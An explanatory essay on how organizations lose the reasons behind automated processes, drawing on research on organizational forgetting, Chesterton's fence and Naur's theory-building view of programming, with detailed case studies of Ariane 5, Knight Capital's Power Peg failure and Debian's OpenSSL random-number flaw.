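# Preserving the ability to reconstruct why automated processes exist

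## Why the reasons behind automated processes get lost

An automated process is a sequence of steps, such as running payroll or grading loans, that software or a machine carries out without a person deciding each one. Its rationale consists of the reasons people had for designing it as they did, including the assumptions they made and the alternatives they rejected. A computer can run a process for decades without the rationale, but the people responsible for the process need it when they want to change something or suspect that something is wrong. By then, those who knew it have often left. This problem is older than artificial intelligence (AI), but it matters more as organizations give AI systems a larger share of their work and still expect people to step in and correct them. For people to be able to do so, an organization has to work out what to write down, what it can recover later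 and what its staff need to remember.

### Knowing how and knowing why

Howard (2026), in *The Last Person Who Knows Why*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary payroll system. The program calculates overtime differently for a small group of employees if they meet certain conditions during one pay period near the end of the year. The rule is forty years old, and nobody in the payroll office knows why it exists. Howard suggests that a labor agreement that has since expired, an older accounting system, or a court order may have required it. Or a bug may have produced a wrong figure in 1987, and somebody then added a second calculation elsewhere to cancel it out.

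All four histories fit the code equally well, but they call for different actions. The office can delete the rule if the agreement has lapsed, but doing so would break the law if the court order still binds. If the cause was the bug, the office would have to remove the faulty rule and the compensating calculation together, because removing only one would make people's pay wrong.

A competent programmer can work out how an automated process works by tracing the conditions and arithmetic in its code. But the code may contain no record of why the process exists, because the reason lies in events outside it, such as a negotiation or a court case.

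Teams that replace old software rely heavily on regression tests, which check whether the software still behaves as it did before the change. A team moving a payroll system from COBOL, an older business programming language, to a newer language such as Java would feed both versions the same employees and compare the results. Howard calls such tests essential, since they can catch a changed rounding rule before it underpays the whole staff. But a pass means only that the new program matches the old one on the cases the team tried. If the overtime rule was a workaround for a reporting limit that vanished twenty years ago, the new system passes by reproducing the workaround. If the team fixed the rule, the test would fail, because any difference from the old output counts as a failure, whether it is a correction or a new mistake.

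The payroll office lacks correctability, which is the ability of the people responsible for a process to notice that it is wrong, know what to change, and change it without causing new harm. Regression tests help the office avoid new harm, but they don't help it notice that a result everyone has accepted for forty years has always been wrong.

Someone could have written down the rationale for the overtime rule. Tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and may be unable to state, is harder to keep. *Banking on the Old Technology* (Randall, Hughes and colleagues, 1998) reports observations of such knowledge in a large British retail bank, where staff used a program called GAPP ("grading and pricing policy") to grade the risk of lending to a business. Only a manager with local knowledge could answer some of the program's questions, such as whether there were anecdotal signs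 of problems. None of the bank's software gave any hint that one double-glazing firm was in trouble. Staff found out when the firm appeared on a list of receiverships and liquidations and the customs authority asked to be paid by building society cheque.

Organizational forgetting is the loss of knowledge an organization once had, because people leave, the knowledge goes unused or records are lost. The term covers both rationale and tacit knowledge, although most research on it concerns practical skill.

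### How automation contributes

When payroll clerks apply an exception to the overtime rules by hand, each new clerk has to learn it, and eventually one asks why it exists. Once a program applies the exception, the office no longer needs anyone who understands it. Employees have no reason to ask about it, so they stop passing on the explanation. Then the people who wrote the rule retire or change jobs, which causes no visible problems because the paychecks still clear.

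Among the remaining staff, users adjust to the odd result, as Howard describes, and auditors learn to expect it. An exception that affects only a few cases does not make the totals look strange. Eventually people take the process's long record of running smoothly as proof that it is right. But the record shows only that the program has done the same thing every year, and a program with an obsolete rule would do that too.

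Organizations also lose the reasons for their decisions when no software is involved. Howard cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, which paid about a million dollars in 2021 for a plan to modernize its own information technology. Less than eighteen months after finalizing the plan, the agency switched to a different strategy. Nobody documented the decision, and in August 2026 GAO's inspector general reported that later officials were not fully aware of the reasoning behind it. Automation probably makes such a loss harder to discover, because people who follow a procedure they do not understand get stuck on unusual cases and have to ask someone, while software keeps running.

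The documented rationale for a process can go out of date even when the process is new. Randall and colleagues argue that the problems of legacy systems, old computer systems that an organization still depends on and finds hard to change, can set in soon after new software arrives. GAPP is one of their examples. The bank had recently introduced it to support lending decisions and save staff time. Staff had to use it, which meant typing in figures that other systems already held. Yet they treated the resulting grade mainly as reassurance about decisions they had already made, or as an opening position for bargaining with the customer. Anyone who later looked up the original justification for GAPP would have learned why the bank installed it but been misled about how staff used it.

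The University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* summarizes an argument by the management researchers Jin Gerlach and Don Lange that machine learning may make matters worse. When a model takes over a task such as quality control, employees use their expertise less and forget it or leave, while new hires never acquire as much. The model learned from past data, so it becomes outdated as conditions change. Updating it takes experts who can judge which variables still matter and which predictions are wrong, and the company now has fewer of them. If the remaining staff have absorbed the outdated model's predictions, their own judgment has deteriorated too. Gerlach and Lange drew this account from earlier research and collected no new data. The mechanism is plausible, but how often it occurs is unknown.

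### How fast organizations forget

Automation can also preserve knowledge. Gerlach and Lange accept that traditional rule-based technology counters forgetting, because it stores knowledge in a stable form. The imaginary payroll program has applied an obscure exception for forty years, during which the entire staff must have changed. A succession of clerks would very likely have made a mistake in that time. Anyone who wants to know exactly how the office calculates a given employee's overtime will do better to consult the code than to rely on people's memories.

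How much this is worth depends on how badly organizations remember without it. Economists have tried to measure that, starting from the learning curve, the common finding that a firm gets cheaper or better at making something the more of it the firm has made. To allow for forgetting, they treat experience as a stock that can shrink. In the notation of David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*,

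E(t) = λE(t − 1) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the firm's stock of experience in period t, q(t) is the experience it gains in that period, and λ is the fraction of its stock that it retains from one period to the next. The firm's rate of forgetting is therefore 1 − λ.

The best-known estimate of how fast organisations lose knowledge comes from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in great numbers during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. César Hidalgo, quoted by kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives their rate as 15 to 25 percent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would retain about 3 to 14 percent of its knowledge after a year. Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed's aircraft production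 provided a second influential case.

Later work has lowered both estimates. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships a yard was building, and found much lower rates of forgetting than the earlier ones. Hidalgo reports Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 percent a month, at which an idle yard would lose between a third and a half of its experience in a year, but Thompson writes in summary that the true rate "may well be zero."

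*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski that challenged forgetting as an explanation for aircraft production costs. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at its maker, McDonnell Douglas, and knew that assembly lines are disrupted by strikes, parts shortages, and airlines with grounded planes demanding parts from unfinished ones. A model that included these disruptions closely matched the MD-80's costs, leaving little to attribute to forgetting. The three economists then applied the model to Lockheed's L-1011 and got a similar result, though it is less certain because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. They also looked at costs around strikes, when supervisors and managers took the workers' places on the line. Costs rose slightly and soon returned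 to normal, as one would expect if an organization keeps its knowledge as long as somebody in it goes on doing the work.

Organizations can lose skill because the people who stay forget or because experienced people leave, and company-level totals cannot separate the two. David and Brachet could separate them because they used records of trauma-related ambulance runs in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 to follow individual paramedics. Both contributed, and turnover had twice the effect of skill decay. They add that a failure to record experience may worsen both, since existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories with and newcomers have nothing to learn from. Ambulance companies are perhaps unusually exposed, because they have to send whichever crew is nearby and available and cannot match the paramedic to the case.

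Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) found nearly the opposite in a detailed study of one car assembly plant, *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*. The plant's workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. When the plant added a second shift, that shift began with a lower defect rate than the first shift's, according to NBER's *Learning by Doing*, a summary of the same research. Absenteeism had only a small effect on defects. Much of what the plant had learned was evidently in its procedures and equipment, where new workers could draw on it from their first day.

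So knowledge of how to do the work seems to survive better than the 1990 estimate implied, at least where an organization builds what it learns into the way the work runs. But the studies track performance, such as the cost of an aircraft or the defects in a car, and don't measure whether people remember the reasons for a process. If a shipyard's workers forget how to weld, the next ship will show it, but an office whose staff forget why it has an overtime exception pays the same wages as before, and no learning curve would register the change. This could have happened even at the car plant, since a second shift can take over good procedures from the first without ever hearing the reasons for them.

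### Whether to keep a rule nobody can explain

The best-known argument for caution is in *The Thing* (1929), by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. *Chesterton's fence*, by Zarncke and Bloom, reproduces the passage, in which a reformer comes upon a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses to allow it until the first can explain what the fence is for. Chesterton reasons that somebody put the fence there and presumably thought it would do some good, so if it looks meaningless, the onlooker has most likely missed something.

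Chesterton objected only to tearing down a fence without knowing why it was built. In the longer extract printed in *On Chesterton's Fence* (Muehlenberg, 2022), he accepts that a reformer who knows how an institution arose may well conclude that its purposes were bad from the start, or "are purposes which are no longer served."

The argument applies imperfectly to software. Nobody puts up a fence by accident, but programs are full of behavior that nobody intended, and the payroll exception may be a bug with no purpose behind it. For that reason, a puzzling line of code deserves less deference than a puzzling fence. However, a fence is in plain view and most of what depends on it is nearby, while the calculation that cancels out the 1987 bug could be anywhere in the program. Chesterton also gives no guidance for a reformer who thinks the matter over, searches the archive and still finds no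 explanation.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that documents alone could never give a new team a full understanding of a program. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argues that programmers mainly produce a "theory" in their own heads, with the program text and its documentation as by-products. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can perform it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it has the form it has. They can also see how best to fit in a new demand. This depends on seeing that the demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur holds that people cannot reduce such resemblances to written criteria, just as they cannot for the likeness between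 two faces.

His main evidence is the story of two teams working on a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B set out to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer, with the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. When group A reviewed group B's proposals, it found that several of the major ones ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and instead used patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. Group A's members saw this at once and suggested easy solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without guidance from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible beneath their additions but was no longer useful.

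A second case supports the same conclusion. It involved a monitoring system for industrial production with about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's fault-finders had worked with the system since its design, and they diagnosed problems almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated code. Programmers at the installations had full documentation and guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders could resolve easily.

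Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, Howard's payroll program has been dead for years. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from its documentation alone. Even with some outside help, he expects revival to be costly and to produce a theory that differs from the original. He would rather discard the old program text and let a new team solve the problem afresh, which he thinks will cost no more and possibly less.

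In Naur's two cases, which come from his own experience or from people close to the events, able and willing readers failed to get from good documents what the designers could explain in conversation. Two such cases are not enough to prove that writing this knowledge down is impossible. For that claim, Naur relies on his philosophical argument about resemblance. A reader may accept that some knowledge can't be written down without accepting that this applies to the reason for a particular rule, which can be as short as "A court ordered this in 1986."

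His remedy has its own weakness. A team writing a new compiler can look up the definition of the language, and a team writing a new payroll system can look up current tax law and contracts. But the payroll team won't look for a court order that nobody remembers. If it starts afresh, the exception required by that order will disappear without anyone having decided to remove it. Chesterton warned against removing things in this way, without knowing why they were there.

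Many managers would find both men too demanding. On a more pragmatic view, an organization needs software that behaves acceptably in tests, but it doesn't need to know why the software behaves that way. Howard describes the typical modernization project as working roughly like this. The team documents current behavior and builds tests, and the replacement has to produce the same results. This approach is reasonable because employees and customers rely on what the program does, whatever its author intended, and searching forty years of files may cost more than the rule ever will. Pragmatists can also object to Chesterton that if failing to find a reason were enough to protect a rule, the worst-documented rules would be the safest from removal, and an organization could only ever add rules.

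Forgetting can even be useful. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, by Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips in MIT Sloan Management Review, distinguishes accidental from purposeful forgetting and harmful from beneficial. Accidental forgetting costs companies millions of dollars a year because they have to reinvent or buy back what they once knew. But a company that wants to change often has to forget old knowledge that ties it to the past, along with bad habits it may have picked up from a partner. By this account, losing some of what departing staff know does no harm.

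Martin de Holan and Phillips want companies to manage forgetting by discarding what they should and keeping the rest, which requires someone who can tell the two apart. Their argument is therefore only a weak defense of ignorance. A payroll office that drops an overtime exception because the labor agreement has expired is forgetting on purpose. If it drops the exception because the new software has no field for it, the forgetting is accidental, even if the outcome is the same. Relying on tests alone works well only while a process's old behavior is acceptable, and the people who most need the process to be correctable are those who can no longer accept that behavior.

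People still disagree about who bears the burden of proof once the reason for a process is lost, but the harm a mistake could do seems a better guide than any general rule. A payroll office can change an odd overtime calculation for a few employees and restore it if someone complains, but a reactor setting can't be tested that way. Howard advises a payroll office to look for the source of each rule by searching old papers and interviewing people, and to record the reasoning for the rules it keeps. A language model can help read the code, though its account of an unrecorded motive is still a guess. If the search fails, Howard says the office should record that the reason is unknown, "instead of quietly inventing a history for it," and leave the decision about the rule to whoever has authority over pay.

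## Three failures of code whose purpose was not understood: Ariane 5, Knight Capital and Debian

A mistake with the unexplained overtime rule in the imaginary payroll office would cost a few employees part of their pay. Three real failures did far more damage, and investigators or researchers documented each one well enough to trace it to a decision about old code. The engineers who built the Ariane 5 rocket kept a function that the rocket did not need. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, accidentally restarted a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. A maintainer at Debian, which publishes a free operating system, removed a line that a debugging tool had flagged, and for about twenty months Debian computers produced encryption keys that an attacker could guess.

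### Ariane 5: keeping a function from an older rocket

Ariane 5 flew for the first time on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana. About 37 seconds after engine ignition began, the rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency, CNES, appointed the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), appeared within seven weeks. The report's explanation is unusually secure because searchers recovered both failed guidance units from the swamp and savanna around the launch site, investigators read out the units' memories, and simulations using the flight's actual trajectory reproduced the same chain of events.

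To steer a rocket, the main computer needs continuous data on the rocket's orientation and movement. On Ariane 5, this data came from an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own small computer. The rocket carried two, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed. The unit's design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, particularly the software.

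Before launch, each unit aligns itself by working out the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. This works only if the rocket is standing still at a known place. After lift-off the calculation is useless, because the program treats the rocket's movement as sensor error. Even so, the alignment function was set to run for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

The designers of earlier Ariane rockets had a good reason for this. On Ariane 4, the units went into flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown, and four seconds later the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If alignment had stopped by the time controllers halted the countdown within those four seconds, they would have had to repeat the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more and could have made them miss a short launch window. So the designers let alignment run for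 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control and let the countdown restart without a new alignment. They made this decision more than ten years before the accident, and it proved useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence, so the feature no longer served a purpose. The project kept it anyway, for what the Board called "commonality reasons." The Board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4 unless somebody proved the change necessary. This is a reasonable general policy, since any change to tested flight software can introduce a fault, but the software had earned its good record on Ariane 4, which flew differently from Ariane 5.

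While it ran, the alignment function repeatedly calculated a number called the horizontal bias, or BH, which indicated how precise the alignment was. BH depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. The program computed it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold fractions and very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4, BH stayed within this range with an adequate margin. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off BH became too large to fit. The conversion failed with an operand error.

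Programmers can protect a conversion by adding instructions to handle values outside the permitted range. These instructions take up computing time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80 percent for the unit's computer. The engineers therefore analyzed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because further reasoning suggested that these had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety.

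The reasoning was wrong for BH. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine how the unprotected variables would behave. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

The Board also found no reference to the justification in the source code. A reviewer reading the program would have seen protected conversions near unprotected ones, with nothing to indicate whether the difference was a calculated saving or an oversight. Partners at several contractual levels had made the decision jointly, but the Board thought the amount of documentation had left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately," from outside reviewers. In its foreword, the Board praised the Ariane 5 program for the "completeness and traceability" of its documents. Both judgments can be true, because a project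 can file every document properly and still give a reader who starts from a line of code no way to find the reasoning behind it.

The overflow need not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. Shutting down made sense for a random hardware fault, because the spare unit would still work. The Board traced the rule to the Ariane program's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. But a design error in the software affects both units, and the backup had stopped about 0.05 seconds before the active one. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, the boosters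 separated under the aerodynamic load, and the self-destruct system fired.

The project's extensive tests missed all of this. The supplier tested the unit for environmental conditions more rigorously than Ariane 5 required, but never ran it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project first planned to include the real units, with artificial sensor signals, in the full system simulations. In 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already qualified. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as proof that the unit would suit Ariane 5.

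The Board found that a realistic simulation could have detected the failure. This supports relying on tests rather than explanations, since a simulation could have done so even if nobody knew why the alignment function existed. But somebody had to choose what to simulate, and the case for including the new trajectory would have been much stronger if the engineers had known that the safety of an unprotected variable depended on it.

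The Board recommended switching off alignment immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running no software function in flight unless the flight needs it. It also asked for a review of all flight software to identify the implicit assumptions in the code "and its justification documents." Reviewers were to judge the substance of the arguments rather than only check that verification had been done. The Board also recommended giving the justification documents the same attention as the code and finding better ways to keep the two consistent.

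### Knight Capital: reviving a retired program

The old code at Knight Capital was not supposed to run. In 2011 and 2012 the firm accounted for roughly ten percent of trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its accident on 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

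Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which could split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send those to different trading venues. An older part of SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled.

The firm stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers in working order. In 2005 its programmers wanted the counting function for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS sequence. They did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Power Peg could still send child orders, but it no longer had a working count to stop it.

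For seven years this did no harm. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a program for orders from small investors, to begin on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The programmers intended to replace Power Peg with the new code. They also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting, so that "yes" would activate the new function instead of Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if no server that received the orders still had the old code.

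SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. The eighth server still had Power Peg instead of the new code on the first day of the new program.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system responded to some early orders by emailing a group of Knight's staff. By the 9:30 market open, it had sent 97 emails, each mentioning SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled." But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. Even someone who opened one would have needed to know what Power Peg was to understand the warning.

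After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made some 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, covering 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. It was left with a net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades also moved the market, with prices changing by more than ten percent in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half the volume.

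#### Why the repair made things worse

Knight's technicians had to look for the fault while SMARS continued to send orders. In one attempt to stop them, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a sensible guess, because the new code was the most recent change to the system, the trouble had begun on its first day, and returning to the previous version is an ordinary response to a bad release.

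But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes," which started Power Peg on any server without the new code. Those seven servers still had the old code too, so they began to do what the eighth was doing. The previous version of SMARS had been harmless only as long as nobody sent it flagged orders. The technicians would have had to know the flag's former meaning to see the danger, and know about the change made in 2005 to see how large it was.

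Staff also could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares were coming from, because the shares accumulated in an account that held positions from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could halt trading. The firm's monitoring screen did not show account limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Knight also had no supervisory procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

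The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses nearly bankrupted the company. Within a year, Knight's parent company had combined with GETCO. The SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million settlement was its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

Most of the safeguards that the SEC thought could have helped are checks that require little understanding of the old program. A second person could have compared the eight servers, a monitoring system could have picked up the emails, and a test in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped. But poor records did some of the damage. The firm's written description of its risk controls was incomplete and in places inaccurate, so reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting it before they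 could evaluate the controls. Knight had also failed to record its first assessment of those controls well enough for later reviewers to find the gaps in it.

Knight could have reviewed its systems more widely after an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added the test data to a list of things to check, but it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Any firm that understood its last failure only as a list of steps to avoid could have responded as narrowly.

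### Debian: removing the line that made keys unpredictable

Debian's mistake was to remove important code from OpenSSL, a library of encryption functions that many other programs use. Debian distributes such software as packages, sometimes with its own changes, and other systems such as Ubuntu build on Debian's versions. In April 2006, a user asked for a change to OpenSSL's random number generator so that it would stop triggering warnings in Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors in running programs (Debian *Bug#363516*, 2006).

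Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, and a program cannot create unpredictability on its own, because it always computes the same output from the same input. OpenSSL therefore takes in data that an attacker would struggle to predict, for example from the operating system's source of random numbers. It mixes this data into a store called the entropy pool and uses the pool to generate its random numbers. An attacker who knows everything that went into the pool can work out those numbers.

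Valgrind's warnings led to two places in the source code that contained the same instruction, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j)`, which mixes the contents of a memory buffer into the pool. One copy was in the function that hands out random numbers. Before filling a caller's buffer, that function mixed in whatever the buffer already contained, on the theory that this might add a little unpredictability and could do no harm. The other copy was in the function that adds data to the pool. Both could receive memory that a program had not yet filled, which is usually a sign of a bug, and Valgrind was right to report it. But Edge (2008) explained in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that deleting the first copy might slightly reduce the randomness in the pool, while deleting the second effectively stopped any from getting in.

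The programmer Russ Cox thought the error was reasonable. In *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008), he points out that OpenSSL's developers had already provided a way to switch off the harmless copy for users of Purify, a commercial tool similar to Valgrind. A comment beside it read "purify complains." Since one of the two identical lines could evidently be removed, it was natural to suppose that the other could be too.

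On 1 May 2006 Kurt Roeckx, the Debian maintainer, wrote to an OpenSSL development mailing list, quoted the two lines and suggested disabling both. He admitted that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG," the random number generator. Someone with an openssl.org address replied that he favored removing them if it helped with debugging. A second person, apparently from outside the project, reported that the existing Purify option had got rid of all the warnings. That option disabled only the harmless line, but Roeckx disabled both.

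After the flaw became known, the two projects disagreed about who was to blame. Ben Laurie, a core member of the OpenSSL team, called Debian's change a "stunning example" of the harm done by blindly fixing what security tools report. Laurie (2008), in *The perils of security tools*, presented it as proof of his long-standing complaint that distributors make software less secure. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, blamed both projects. Laurie said Roeckx had written to the wrong list, but OpenSSL's website described that list as the place to discuss development, and the address Laurie recommended appeared nowhere in the documentation. Edge agreed with Laurie, however, that Roeckx should have submitted the change itself to OpenSSL, which would probably have examined it more closely and rejected it.

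Cox likewise thought that a developer who saw the old and new files side by side would likely have caught the mistake, and suspected that whoever answered the email had not looked at the code. One of Cox's readers pointed out that advice to remove a line "if it helps with debugging" could refer to a temporary change on a programmer's own machine, and Cox conceded that he had not considered this. So Roeckx may have asked about a permanent change and received an answer about a temporary one.

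#### How few keys remained

With the second line gone, the contents of outside data no longer entered the pool. Almost the only thing that still varied was the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. OpenSSL included it so that related processes would not produce identical random numbers, and nobody had meant it to make keys secret. On the affected systems it could be any whole number from 1 to 32,767. The results also differed among three types of processor, so the Debian Wiki counts

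32,767 × 3 = 98,301

possible streams of random numbers. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, found a further source of variation. OpenSSL's key-making tools look for a file of saved random data in the user's home directory. Because of the flaw, the file's contents made no difference, but its presence did, and older and newer versions of the software behaved differently when it was missing. That makes three cases for each processor. Allowing for 32,768 process IDs, the total for any given key size is

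32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912

This is slightly more than 2^18, so an attacker faced only about 18 bits of uncertainty, even though a key might be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. A generator that starts from 128 unpredictable bits has 2^128 possible starting points, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Each key in this kind of encryption has a public half that anyone may see and a private half that the owner keeps secret. An attacker could generate every possible pair in advance, which took hours to days, and then look up a public key to find its private half.

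With so few possible keys, duplicates should have been common. If process IDs were evenly spread, a little over 200 keys made under the same conditions would have had a 50% chance of including a matching pair. Yet potentially weak keys date from 17 September 2006, according to the Debian Wiki, and Debian did not announce the flaw until 13 May 2008.

The flaw was hard to detect partly because each stream of numbers looked random when examined alone. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found it, since a tester would have to compare the output of many separate runs. The process ID also helped hide the flaw by preventing the complete repetition that somebody would soon have noticed. Luciano Bello, who reported the flaw, seems to have come across it by accident while generating large quantities of prime numbers, some of which recurred. Others had seen signs of it before the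 announcement. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes finding it nearly a year before Bello's report and telling no one, and *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024) describes an encounter with it at a web-hosting company in March 2008.

#### How slowly people replaced the keys

Restoring the line fixed the generator, but the keys it had already made were still weak. In its advisory, quoted in *Cryptographic weakness on Debian systems* (2008), Debian told users to recreate all keys made with the affected versions. Computers that had never run Debian were also at risk, because a user might have made a key on a Debian machine and installed it on another server for logging in. Debian suspended key-based logins on its own computers and, Edge reports, reset every password in case attackers had captured some from traffic they could now decrypt.

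To measure how the rest of the internet responded, Yilek and colleagues obtained a list of 59,100 addresses of secure web servers that people on the University of California, San Diego, network had used. They contacted each address about once a day for 173 days, starting on 17 May 2008. They had generated all the weak keys themselves, so they could recognize one when a server sent it. Of the 51,838 servers that answered at least once, 751 (about 1.5 percent) had a weak key at some point.

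By the last day, 507 of these had changed to a sound key, 38 had stopped responding and 206 were still vulnerable. The paper gives the share still vulnerable as 30 percent, but its counts give 27 percent. Either figure is high for well-used servers almost six months after a public warning. Administrators had dealt with other serious flaws much faster, typically fixing half the affected machines within 10 to 20 days and almost none after the first month. They replaced these keys slowly, throughout the survey.

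Part of the explanation is that installing an update was not enough. A secure website normally needs a certificate, in which an outside company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to that site, so replacing the key meant getting a new certificate. Many administrators may have waited for the old certificate to expire, since certificates usually had to be renewed every year or two. Yilek and colleagues add that delay could be rational, because most browsers did not check whether an authority had revoked a certificate. A thief who already had the old key could therefore go on impersonating the site even after its owner had replaced the key.

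Some certificate authorities did not catch the weak keys either. In 16 cases the same authority renewed a certificate for the same weak key, and in 8 more a different authority issued a new certificate for it. Another 22 servers switched from a sound key to a weak one during the survey. This all happened after the reason for rejecting the keys was public and detection programs were available, although some of those programs had gaps.

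The survey covered servers popular with a university's students and staff, so it probably missed many neglected machines. Among the servers it covered, those with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for and which are common on less important sites, were slower to change. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a later scan by Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman that still found Debian's weak keys in 2013 on 31,111 computers that accepted remote logins, 0.34 percent of those it examined.

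### Would a written reason have prevented these failures?

Debian is the clearest case of a failure that a comment could have prevented. A single comment saying that all outside randomness enters the pool through this line would very likely have stopped Roeckx, who was looking for exactly that information. Edge thought some documentation in the code was essential. One reader replied to Edge's other article that OpenSSL's documentation did explain the use of unfilled memory and how to turn it off, but that explanation covered the odd, harmless line. People tend to write down the reasons for what looks strange. The line that mattered was an ordinary instruction doing the main job of its function, and whoever wrote it could easily have thought a comment unnecessary.

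He also asked the people who knew the program, as advocates of living expertise would want. Naur trusted a program's designers more than its documentation, but experts can help only if they look at the right code and understand what the questioner plans to do with their answer. A comment beside the line would at least have referred to the right code.

Two different reasons could have helped on Ariane 5, though one was more promising than the other. A note about countdown holds would have let engineers see that alignment after lift-off had no use on the new rocket. It might not have changed anything, because the project kept the function for commonality, and a team can want commonality even when it knows a feature is useless. Chesterton's fence doesn't help here either, because it is a warning only against removing things.

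A note explaining why BH had no protection would have been more valuable, provided it was specific. "Safe as long as horizontal velocity builds up no faster than on Ariane 4" would have given a reviewer a condition that anyone with the new trajectory could check, whereas "large margin of safety" would just have reassured them. However, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the designers had never fully worked out which values BH might take after lift-off, so they could not have written the specific note without first doing that analysis. Having to write a note might have prompted them to do it, but a busy team could just as easily have written the reassuring version.

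Of the three failures, Knight's gives the weakest support for recording why code exists. Nothing in the SEC order suggests that the accident happened because the firm had forgotten what Power Peg was for. Knight's programmers knew the code was there and meant to delete it, but a technician missed a server. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented the accident more reliably than documenting its purpose, just as switching off alignment at lift-off would have saved Ariane 5 regardless of what anyone had written about BH. Old code that can still run needs either an owner who keeps testing it or removal by someone who knows what else depends on it.

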